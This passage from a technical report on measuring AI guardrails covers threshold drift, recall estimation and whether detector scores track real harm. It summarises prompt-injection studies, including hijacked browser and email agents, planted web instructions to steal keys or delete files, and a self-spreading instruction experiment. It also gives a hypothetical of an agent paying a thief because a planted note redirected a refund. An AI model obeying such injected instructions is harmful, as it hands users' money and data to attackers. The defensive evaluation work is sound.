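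Agreement between reviewers depends on the question. For *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, three people judged whether an injection had changed an agent's behaviour. Working from written definitions, they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.851. Turan asked three simulated reviewers, all language models, how risky 125 actions were, and their kappa was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. Reviewers probably agree more easily on what happened than on how much risk is acceptable, though people might have agreed more than these models did.

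None of these studies measures how accurately people review flags from an injection, personal-data or adherence guardrail in live use, or tests whether reviewers come to trust the detector's score. The risk is that reviewers can be right most of the time without reading the outputs. If only 8% of flags are correct, a reviewer who releases every flagged output is right 92% of the time, and if 98% are correct, one who blocks them all is right 98% of the time.

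Reviewers who tend to follow the score can also distort the thresholds. Moderation API offers a tool that recommends the thresholds that best match reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers agreed with the score where it was wrong, the tool will treat their agreement as evidence that it was right. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the score.

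## Checking thresholds and missed cases in live traffic

Reviewers' verdicts can also show whether a threshold still works. A threshold that flagged 1% of harmless outputs in testing may flag several times as many in use. Reviewing flagged outputs will reveal this, but it can't show how many violations the guardrail misses.

### When live traffic differs from the test data

Some of the difference is due to chance. A threshold chosen to flag ten of 200 harmless outputs depends heavily on a few high scores. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) measured this effect for a watermark detector. Across 20 random splits of the same data into groups of 200 and 800, thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate produced actual rates from about 2.4% to 8.6%.

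A change in the kind of text can matter much more. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors for prompts, each with four language models. They set every threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. One reached only 5.2%, but most were above 9%, roughly the highest rate that chance would explain. On ToxicChat, another collection of real prompts, the MTK detector's false-positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%.

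The small sample wasn't the main cause. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR was lower. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts also worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly. Part of the problem is that MTK and a second detector had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so they scored Dolly prompts unusually low. But detectors that hadn't used Dolly this way mostly exceeded the target too.

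Thresholds held up much better in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public contest to attack an email assistant. The organisers tuned each detector to an FPR below 5% on an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails, then tested the same settings on 1,000 real business emails from Enron.

| Detector | FPR on Enron emails |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% |
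| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 5.0% |
| Any of the four | 10.0% |

The combined rate would have been about 14% if the errors were independent, so the detectors must often have flagged the same emails.

This result is encouraging, but the organisers left some margin by aiming for less than 5%, and they both tuned and tested the detectors on emails. The text classifier also missed many attacks at a strict threshold. When Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the first phase of the contest at that setting, its two versions caught 60% and 68%.

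Even a change of template can make a threshold unreliable. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail based on text similarity flagged none of 192 harmless replies when its threshold was set. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. Chance can't explain this, since zero flags in 192 would be very unlikely if the true rate were above about 1.5%. The stricter threshold had also reduced the number of violations caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

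### New versions of a detector or model

The old threshold usually no longer applies after the detector is replaced. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares six models that decide when a conversational assistant should offer a hint. This task differs from guardrail scoring, but both turn a score into a decision. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% ranged from 0.205 for Gemma-3-270M to 0.725 for SmolLM2-360M.

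At Gemma's lower threshold, SmolLM2 would have a false-alarm rate above 10%, because its rate already reaches 10% at a threshold of 0.370. At SmolLM2's threshold, Gemma would raise few false alarms but miss many more of the moments that needed a hint. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered Gemma's F1 by 28 percentage points.

A hosted detector can change without the operator doing anything. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. An operator can check for such changes by scoring the same stored outputs every day. If the scores suddenly move, the vendor has probably changed the detector.

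Updating the main model can also shift a detector's scores, especially if the detector reads the model's internal state. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained small classifiers on the main model's internal state to detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold for a 1% FPR, then replaced the main model without changing the classifier or threshold. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

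Eight of the ten increases followed a switch from a base model to a version tuned to follow instructions, which is rare in a live service. Among the eight updates from one tuned version to another, one more than doubled the FPR and another cut it by about 95%. The update that cut the FPR also reduced recall from 74% to 37%. An operator who monitored only complaints about wrongful blocks would not have noticed the drop in recall.

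To restore the FPR after an update, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. This required no new labels and brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target in the nine cases where they tried it. Comparing the number of flags on stored harmless prompts before and after an update also helped detect the problem. In a larger set of 156 cases, this method identified 94% of those in which the FPR had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC.

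Most output guardrails read only text, so a new main model affects them through the wording of its replies. This can still matter. WildGuard's calibration, for example, varied greatly depending on which model wrote the reply.

### Why reviewing flags can't reveal recall

Suppose a service produces 100,000 outputs, the guardrail flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 400 as violations.

| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
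|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | Unknown | Unknown | 99,000 |

Precision is 40%. The FPR is almost certainly about 0.6%, because there were 600 false flags among nearly 100,000 harmless outputs, and missed violations among the 99,000 unflagged outputs would change the rate little. But recall can't be determined from the reviewed flags, which would be the same whether the guardrail missed 20 violations (95% recall) or 4,000 (9%).

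The operator therefore has to review some outputs that the guardrail didn't flag. If a random sample of 2,000 contains four violations, then:

missed violations ≈ 99,000 × 4 / 2,000 = 198

recall ≈ 400 / (400 + 198) = 67%

This estimate is rough because it depends on only four cases. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 54 to 507, so recall could be from 44% to 88%. If the operator reviewed 8,000 outputs and found 16 violations, the interval for recall would narrow to 55% to 78%. At two minutes each, the extra 6,000 reviews would take 200 hours.

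Even if the sample of 2,000 contained no violations, the guardrail could still have missed about 150 overall, which would put recall at 73%.

Random samples are of little use for finding very rare violations. If the guardrail missed only ten attacks, a sample of 2,000 would contain none of them about 82% of the time. The operator then has to plant test attacks and count how many the guardrail catches. This measures recall only for the kinds of attack planted.

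### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed violations are often more common just below the threshold, so reviewing more outputs there can give a better estimate from the same number of reviews. Suppose 4,500 of the unflagged outputs score just below the threshold and 94,500 score lower. The operator again reviews 2,000.

| Score | Outputs | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight | Estimated missed |
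|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,500 | 500 | 22 | 9 | 198 |
| Lower | 94,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 63 | 0 |

The weight is the number of outputs that each reviewed output represents, here 4,500 / 500 and 94,500 / 1,500. Recall is again about 67%, but the interval is now roughly 47% to 76%. Without weights, scaling up the 22 violations found in 2,000 reviews would give 1,089 missed violations and a recall of 27%, because suspicious outputs make up a far larger share of the sample than of the traffic.

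Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower-scoring group. One violation in its sample would have counted as 63 and reduced the recall estimate to 61%. This group still needs sampling because some detectors give missed attacks scores near zero.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared two ways of estimating recall for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups and weighting the results reduced the spread of the estimates to 0.014, from 0.034 with random sampling. The average estimate was about 0.95 with both methods.

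The gain depends on how well the scores predict errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined grouping with score-based sampling within each group. In the best example they discuss, on images of handwritten digits, random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels for the same precision. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did better. The ideal split of reviews between groups depends on how common errors are in each, which the operator doesn't know in advance but can make a first guess at from a small pilot sample.

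*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. The system favours content with many views and a high risk score, then weights each item by one divided by its chance of selection. Every item can be selected, even if its risk score is low.

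Errors in the labels can outweigh these gains. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content, about half of the apparent violations are false. Dobi and colleagues give a correction, where f is the labeller's FPR and r is its recall:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

In the random sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs, the measured share of violations was 0.2%. If f is 0.1% and r is 90%, the true share is about 0.11%. In that case, the guardrail missed about 110 violations instead of 198, and its recall is 78% instead of 67%. This correction requires a good estimate of f, which is hard to get when f is so small. Since the sample has only four apparent violations, it is easier to have a second person check each one.

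### What to record

For every output, the application should record the score, the decision, the threshold, the versions of the detector, main model and prompt, the tools involved, the language and the user group. If the detector failed, the record should show that no score exists, so that nobody counts the output as harmless. For reviewed outputs, the application should also record the reviewer's verdict and the probability that the output was selected for review, which the operator needs to calculate sampling weights. Because these records may contain personal data, the operator should mask the text where possible and limit who can read it.

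If the scores are stored, an operator can test a higher threshold without new reviews by counting how many false flags and confirmed violations among the 1,000 reviewed flags would fall below it. A lower threshold would flag outputs that nobody has reviewed, so the operator has to estimate its effects from the sample just below the current threshold.

The records can also be used to calculate error rates for separate groups, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem in one of them. If 2% of harmless outputs are in a new language and have an FPR of 10%, while the rest have an FPR of 0.6%, the overall FPR is only 0.8%. Dobi and colleagues use one daily sample to produce estimates by country and by part of the site. A small group may need extra reviews.

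### When to reset a threshold

Some changes should trigger a check before the new version handles real requests.

| Change | What may happen | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New detector or detector version | The same score has a different meaning | Score recent outputs with both versions and choose a new threshold |
| New main model | Harmless replies receive different scores | Run stored harmless requests through the new model |
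| New prompt or template | Ordinary replies begin to look like violations | Repeat known harmless tasks and count the flags |
| New tool or output format | The detector receives unfamiliar text or tool names | Replay tool calls on clean data |
| New language or user group | Error rates differ from the average | Review a separate sample from that group |

These checks mostly measure false positives. The operator should also run known violations through the new version, because a threshold that restores the old false positive rate may not restore the old recall. The operator needs fresh labels to fit a new calibration curve and has to recertify any guaranteed threshold.

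Measuring a low FPR precisely takes many harmless outputs. If the true rate is 1%, 1,000 outputs give a 95% range of about 0.4% to 1.6%, and narrowing it to 0.8% to 1.2% takes nearly 10,000. The set should include flagged outputs that reviewers have cleared, because these are the harmless outputs with the highest scores. Without them, the new threshold would be too low.

Other changes happen without warning, so the operator should also monitor the number of flags. If the service normally flags 1,000 of its 100,000 daily outputs, the count would usually vary by chance between about 940 and 1,060. A jump to 1,300 means something has changed. If reviewers still confirm only 400 violations, the extra flags are false and the threshold may need resetting. If they confirm 700, violations have probably become more common, and raising the threshold to reduce the workload would let more of them through.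 Traffic also varies by weekday and season, so the operator should compare similar days.

How often to take samples is less clear. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists the best monitoring schedule as an open question and describes validated methods as still at an early stage. Reviewing about 300 unflagged outputs a day is reasonable and gives a sample of roughly 2,000 each week. After any change listed in the table, the operator should start a new sample, because the old one came from a system that is no longer running.

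## How well scores track harm

Recall, false-positive rates and calibration compare scores with labels, so they can't show whether acting on a score prevents harm. A correct label can describe something that would never have hurt anyone. For the online shop's support agent, the chain from score to harm might look like this.

| | Injection | Personal data | Instruction adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
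| Score | A product record scores 0.97 | A phone number in a reply scores 0.9 | A reply meets four of its five requirements |
| Label | The record contains an injected instruction | The text is a real phone number | The reply promises a forbidden refund |
| Event | The agent sends money to the attacker | A stranger receives another customer's number | The shop pays the refund |
| Harm | The customer loses the money | The stranger makes threatening calls | The shop loses the money |

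Construct validity is the degree to which a label captures the concept the operator cares about. A label that means only "this is a phone number" has weak construct validity for privacy, because it does not depend on who receives the number. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome measured independently of the score, such as money arriving in an attacker's account.

The value of a flag depends on every link:

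loss prevented per flag = precision × share of violations that lead to the event × average loss per event

Suppose 8% of flagged tool outputs contain an injection, 10% of those injections would make the agent transfer money, and the average transfer loses 5,000. Blocking a flagged output then prevents an average loss of 0.08 × 0.1 × 5,000, or 40.

The threshold formula should likewise use the average loss from a missed injection. In this example that is 500, not 5,000, because nine in ten missed injections do nothing. If a wrongful block causes a loss of 5, an operator who entered 5,000 would get a threshold of 0.1% instead of 1% and block many more harmless outputs.

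### Injections that are present and injections that work

Even a perfect injection classifier would flag harmless injections along with dangerous ones, and many real injections are not dangerous. Google scanned an archive of the public web and found mostly what seemed to be experiments or pranks by website authors. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives "Tweet like a bird" as one example. Another is text that makes AI summaries tell readers to check facts for themselves, which might be helpful. Other pages contained instructions for agents to steal access keys or delete the user's files, and Google's detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

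Whether a malicious injection works depends partly on the model that reads it. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, run without safeguards, succeeded in 50.7% of attempts with Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% with Opus 4.8 and 5.9% with Mythos Preview. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, although the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. A text classifier gives a web page the same score whichever model reads it, so the chance of a hijack at a score of 0.97 can vary widely between models.

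Attack success also depends on how fully the user specifies the request. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tested an undefended agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In banking tasks, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the choice of action most open, and 13.9% when it was fully specified. These groups are small, but the general pattern also held for agents with prompt-based and filter-based defenses.

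Records of tool calls are better evidence of whether an attack succeeded than the injected text is. At one threshold, Abbasi and colleagues' detector, which was based on behaviour and tool counts, flagged 77.1% of successful attacks and 21.8% of failed ones. It also flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless ones that looked suspicious.

A harmless session that looked suspicious was more likely to trigger an alert than a real attack that failed. Flagging a failed attack is a mistake if the operator wants to find hijacked sessions, but correct if the operator wants to know who is attacking. Whoever labels the sessions has to decide whether failed attacks count as positives before anyone calculates a false-positive rate.

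The difference is clearer in AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues analysed 7,281 attacked sessions, and the attacker achieved their goal in 2,294 of them. The table compares a rule that looks for five fixed attack phrases with AlignmentCheck, which judges the agent's actions without reading tool outputs.

| Detector | No attack, flagged | Failed attack, flagged | Successful attack, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
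| Five attack phrases | 0% | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 17.3% | 21.2% | 90.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.8% | 6.3% | 88.3% |

If 1,000 sessions contained an injection and 100 of the attacks succeeded, the phrase rule would flag about 952 sessions, only a tenth of them hijacked. AlignmentCheck with Claude would flag about 145, of which 88 were hijacked. This makes AlignmentCheck more useful for deciding which sessions to investigate and undo, though the phrase rule is better for counting attacks.

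### What counts as a successful attack

Outcome labels can also be wrong. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's strict check counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details. If an injection makes the agent send money to an account other than the attacker's, the attack counts as a failure even though the user has lost the money.

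AgentDojo can also make the opposite mistake and count a failed attack as successful. Its denial-of-service attacks try to stop the agent from finishing its task, and it counts one as successful whenever the task remains unfinished, even if the agent failed for an unrelated reason. Only 101 of the 2,294 attacks counted as successful are of this type, so the effect on the table is small. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks more broadly for flawed success measures, software bugs and weak attacks.

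The test instructions can also change the outcome. In the trials reported in *Render Before Reading*, no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. *AgentDyn* uses a similar instruction. Attack rates from such tests may be higher than they would be for a product that asks the user before making a payment.

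### When a score measures resemblance

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tests whether a message's similarity to known text predicts what it makes the next agent do. It examines DonkeyRail, a public guardrail that compares an agent's reply with the records it retrieved, using three measures of shared wording. A close match suggests that an injection in one of the records has copied itself into the reply.

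In the experiment, an email agent reads ten records, one of which contains an instruction to add seven to the ticket number in each new email, print the result on a separate line and pass the instruction on. The agent's reply becomes a record for a second agent, whose reply goes to a third, and each agent receives a new ticket number. The first reply counts as spreading the instruction only if both later agents correctly add seven to their own ticket numbers, so copying an earlier answer isn't enough.

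DonkeyRail gave one such reply a score of 0.013. The next two agents received tickets 812170 and 812207, and printed 812177 and 812214.

With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 replies spread the instruction. At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19 and also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. In 68 of those 70 cases, the user had asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template.

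With GPT-6.1 Sol, no reply spread the instruction, so the guardrail had nothing to prevent. Blocking every flagged reply would still have cut the number of legitimate tasks completed from 188 to 93.

DonkeyRail had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original test set, where the positive labels matched the presence of a fixed role-play phrase. A measure of shared wording can easily detect such a phrase, so the score and the label depended on the same surface features, a problem called criterion contamination. In the new test, the AUROC for detecting replies that spread the instruction was 0.716 against other replies to the same attacks and 0.644 against legitimate replies. The test sets differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

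A near-perfect AUROC on a substitute label guarantees nothing about behaviour. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the substitute label is positive for every score above 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 1. Suppose also that the label matches the reply's real effect with probability a, whatever the exact score. A harmful reply then scores in the upper half with probability a, and a harmless one with probability 1 − a. The harmful reply scores higher if it is in the upper half and the harmless one is in the lower half, which has probability a². If both are in the same half, which has probability 2a(1 − a), the harmful reply scores higher half the time:

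AUROC for behaviour = a² + ½ × 2a(1 − a) = a

If the label matches the real effect 60% of the time, the AUROC for behaviour is only 0.6.

The experiment used one harmless sum in place of an attack, and every agent had to read the planted text, so the results don't show how often such instructions would spread through real email. They are still strong evidence against using resemblance to measure danger, especially in applications where users often ask for quotations.

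### Switching a guardrail on and off

When a guardrail blocks an action, evaluators cannot see what the action would have done. The most direct way to measure the guardrail's effect is to run the same tasks and attacks with it on and off, then count the attacks that succeed and the tasks the agent completes.

Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports the drop in successful attacks, and *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) also reports the drop in completed tasks. Attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time with Prompt Guard 2 alone and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone. *CT0* (2026) tested two model-based guards, S1 and S2, on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and *AgentDyn* tested three text classifiers on its open-ended tasks.

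| Guardrail and test | Attacks that succeed, off | Attacks that succeed, on | Tasks completed, off | Tasks completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaFirewall, AgentDojo | 17.6% | 1.75% | 47.7% | 42.7% |
| S1, AgentDojo | 25.0% | 6.3% | 71.9% | 40.6% |
| S2, AgentDojo | 25.0% | 3.1% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| PIGuard, *AutoDojo* | under 10% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 54.4% |
| ProtectAI v2, *AgentDyn* with GPT-4o | 37.8% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
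| PIGuard, *AgentDyn* with GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, *AgentDyn* with GPT-4o | 37.8% | 27.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

A low attack success rate is not enough to show that a guardrail works. ProtectAI v2 stopped nearly every attack in *AgentDyn*, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The benchmark includes useful instructions in tool outputs, such as a request to log in first, and the classifiers often can't tell these from attacks. In *AutoDojo*, PIGuard had a 0% attack success rate against fixed attacks, but 8.2% of the generated attacks got through.

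The lost tasks matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack and the table's rates hold. For every 100,000 tasks, LlamaFirewall would prevent about 16 successful attacks and cause about 5,000 tasks to fail, or roughly 300 failed tasks per attack prevented. For PIGuard in *AutoDojo*, the ratio would be more than 3,500 to one. Prompt Guard 2 lost no harmless tasks in *AgentDyn*, so it might be the best of the three classifiers there even though it stopped far fewer attacks. Its completion rate was higher by four tasks out of 60, which could be chance.

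Prompt Guard 2 causes a different problem when an attack is present. It discards the whole tool output, including the data the agent needs, and the share of attacked tasks completed fell from 55.5% to 20.8%. The overall loss is small if attacks are rare, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could trigger it.

In Liu's replay of harmless tool calls, false flags would have stopped the fewest tasks with Prompt Guard 2, more with PIGuard and the most with ProtectAI v2. In *AgentDyn*, the three classifiers rank in the same order, from most harmless tasks completed to fewest, with all four agent models in the main comparison. Only three classifiers were compared, but this is evidence that counting false flags on clean tool outputs can predict which guardrail will most disrupt ordinary work.

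Recall was a worse guide to harm. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of Liu's AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate, but in *AgentDyn* it reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o by only 28%. The attacks and thresholds differed, so the figures needn't match, but a buyer who relied on the published recall would have expected too large a reduction in attacks.

Anthropic compared two generations of safeguards for its browser agent, using an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be due to chance. VentureBeat reports that in later tests of Opus 4.8, the success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.5%. The new safeguards clearly prevent attacks in these tests, but attack success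 rates don't measure how many harmless tasks the safeguards stop.

### Marked spans and actual exposures

For personal data, the harm is exposure, which means that someone receives information they aren't entitled to. If a customer types in a delivery address and the agent repeats it back, a detector can correctly mark the address, but nobody has learned anything new. If the agent includes the same address in a reply to another customer, that is an exposure, although the text and the score are identical. A detector may also correctly mark the name of a company's chief executive, even though the name is public.

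*Safe Resemblance* illustrates this limit with 64 pairs of invented cases. Both cases in a pair have the same task, contact details and proposed reply, but the policy allows the disclosure in one and forbids it in the other. A detector that reads only the text has to give both cases the same answer, so it gets 64 of the 128 right. A check that also used the policy got all 128 right.

The application can often solve this problem, which a better detector can't. The shop's software could compare a marked address with the one on the logged-in customer's account, and mask it only if they differ.

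An exposure can also happen without any obvious identifier. Suppose a reply mentions a dentist born in 1971 who lives in a town of 20,000 people. If one resident in 1,000 is a dentist, one in 70 was born that year and the two facts are independent, the expected number of matches by chance is:

20,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/70 ≈ 0.29

There is about a 75% chance that nobody else in the town matches, and anyone who knows the town could probably work out who the person is. Privacy Filter has no category for occupations, so it might leave the most revealing detail in the text.

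REDACT, a benchmark by Vats and colleagues, comes closer to measuring exposure than most benchmarks do. It records whether a text discloses something about a person. "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record is a disclosure, while the word "religion" in a policy on hate speech is not. It also labels each item as high, medium or low sensitivity. Recall on the high-sensitivity items was 0.07 for Presidio, 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio's recall was higher on the low-sensitivity items, at 0.23, so it was weakest where detection matters most under the benchmark's labels.

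REDACT's sensitivity levels track harm poorly. The high level mostly follows legal categories such as religion, health and criminal offences, while passwords, card numbers and passport numbers count as medium. Yet a thief could do more damage with a leaked password than with a mention of someone's allergy. Job titles and cities count as low because they identify people only in combination. But REDACT assigns a level to each item separately, so three such details are still rated low even when together they identify a patient.

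People also disagreed about the levels. Two annotators agreed on sensitivity 90.5% of the time, but about 87% agreement would be expected by chance, so their kappa was only 0.25. The language models' recall may be high partly because the texts were generated and may state someone's religion or illness more plainly than real messages do. Much of Privacy Filter's recall came from its broad labels for account and identity numbers, and it still had difficulty detecting religion.

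REDACT's personal data is invented, so a miss can't expose anyone. With the consent of the people in a set of real messages, researchers could give one group of readers masked messages and another the originals, then count how many of those people each group could identify. This would measure re-identification directly, including from details that no detector marks.

### Obedience that does harm

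An agent can cause a loss by following its instructions. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells the agent to complete every task without asking for confirmation, as *AgentDyn* does, and a planted note in an order asks for the refund to go to a new account. An agent that pays at once obeys the system prompt but sends the money to a thief. Asking the customer first would prevent the theft, but an adherence judge would give the agent a lower score for breaking the rule.

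Breaking an instruction can also be harmless. If the limit is 120 words and a reply to a customer has 123, the label "fail" is correct, but the customer probably won't notice.

Defenders of adherence scores can argue that the scores are meant to measure reliability, not harm. This is a good answer as far as measurement goes, because operators need to know how often an agent follows their instructions, even when a breach would hurt nobody. Criterion validity is also easy to establish for rules that code can check, since a reply either contains the case number or doesn't.

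A low score alone doesn't justify blocking an output without considering what harm the breach would do. Reliability also needs its own outcome measure, such as whether customers get their problems solved, because Yoon and colleagues found that a reply can pass its code checks and still answer badly. An operator could compare adherence scores with complaints, repeat contacts and mistaken refunds, then block outputs only for the kinds of breach that predict a real loss.

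### The step from event to harm

The evidence becomes weaker further along the chain.

| Link | Injection | Personal data | Instruction adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to label | Many benchmarks | Many benchmarks | Several comparisons with human labels |
| Label to event | On-and-off tests with simulated tasks and browser agents | Mostly assumption, since benchmarks don't record who receives the data | Direct for rules that code can check, mostly assumption for the rest |
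| Event to harm | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption |

An attack success rate gives every completed attack the same weight, whether it empties a bank account or sends one unwanted email. Web scans count planted instructions but not how many people they harm. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had demonstrated such attacks in controlled settings, and studies how common they are on real web pages and what they aim to do. Estimating the loss per attack still requires records of real incidents.

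Operators can collect some of this evidence themselves. After a mistaken refund or a privacy complaint, they can look up the stored score of the output that caused it and record the size of the loss. For low-risk checks, such as one on reply length, they can have the check record scores without blocking anything on a random share of traffic, then compare complaints with the rest. They shouldn't do this for checks on bank transfers or other customers' data. Using a test system with invented accounts is a safer way to find out what a missed violation would do.
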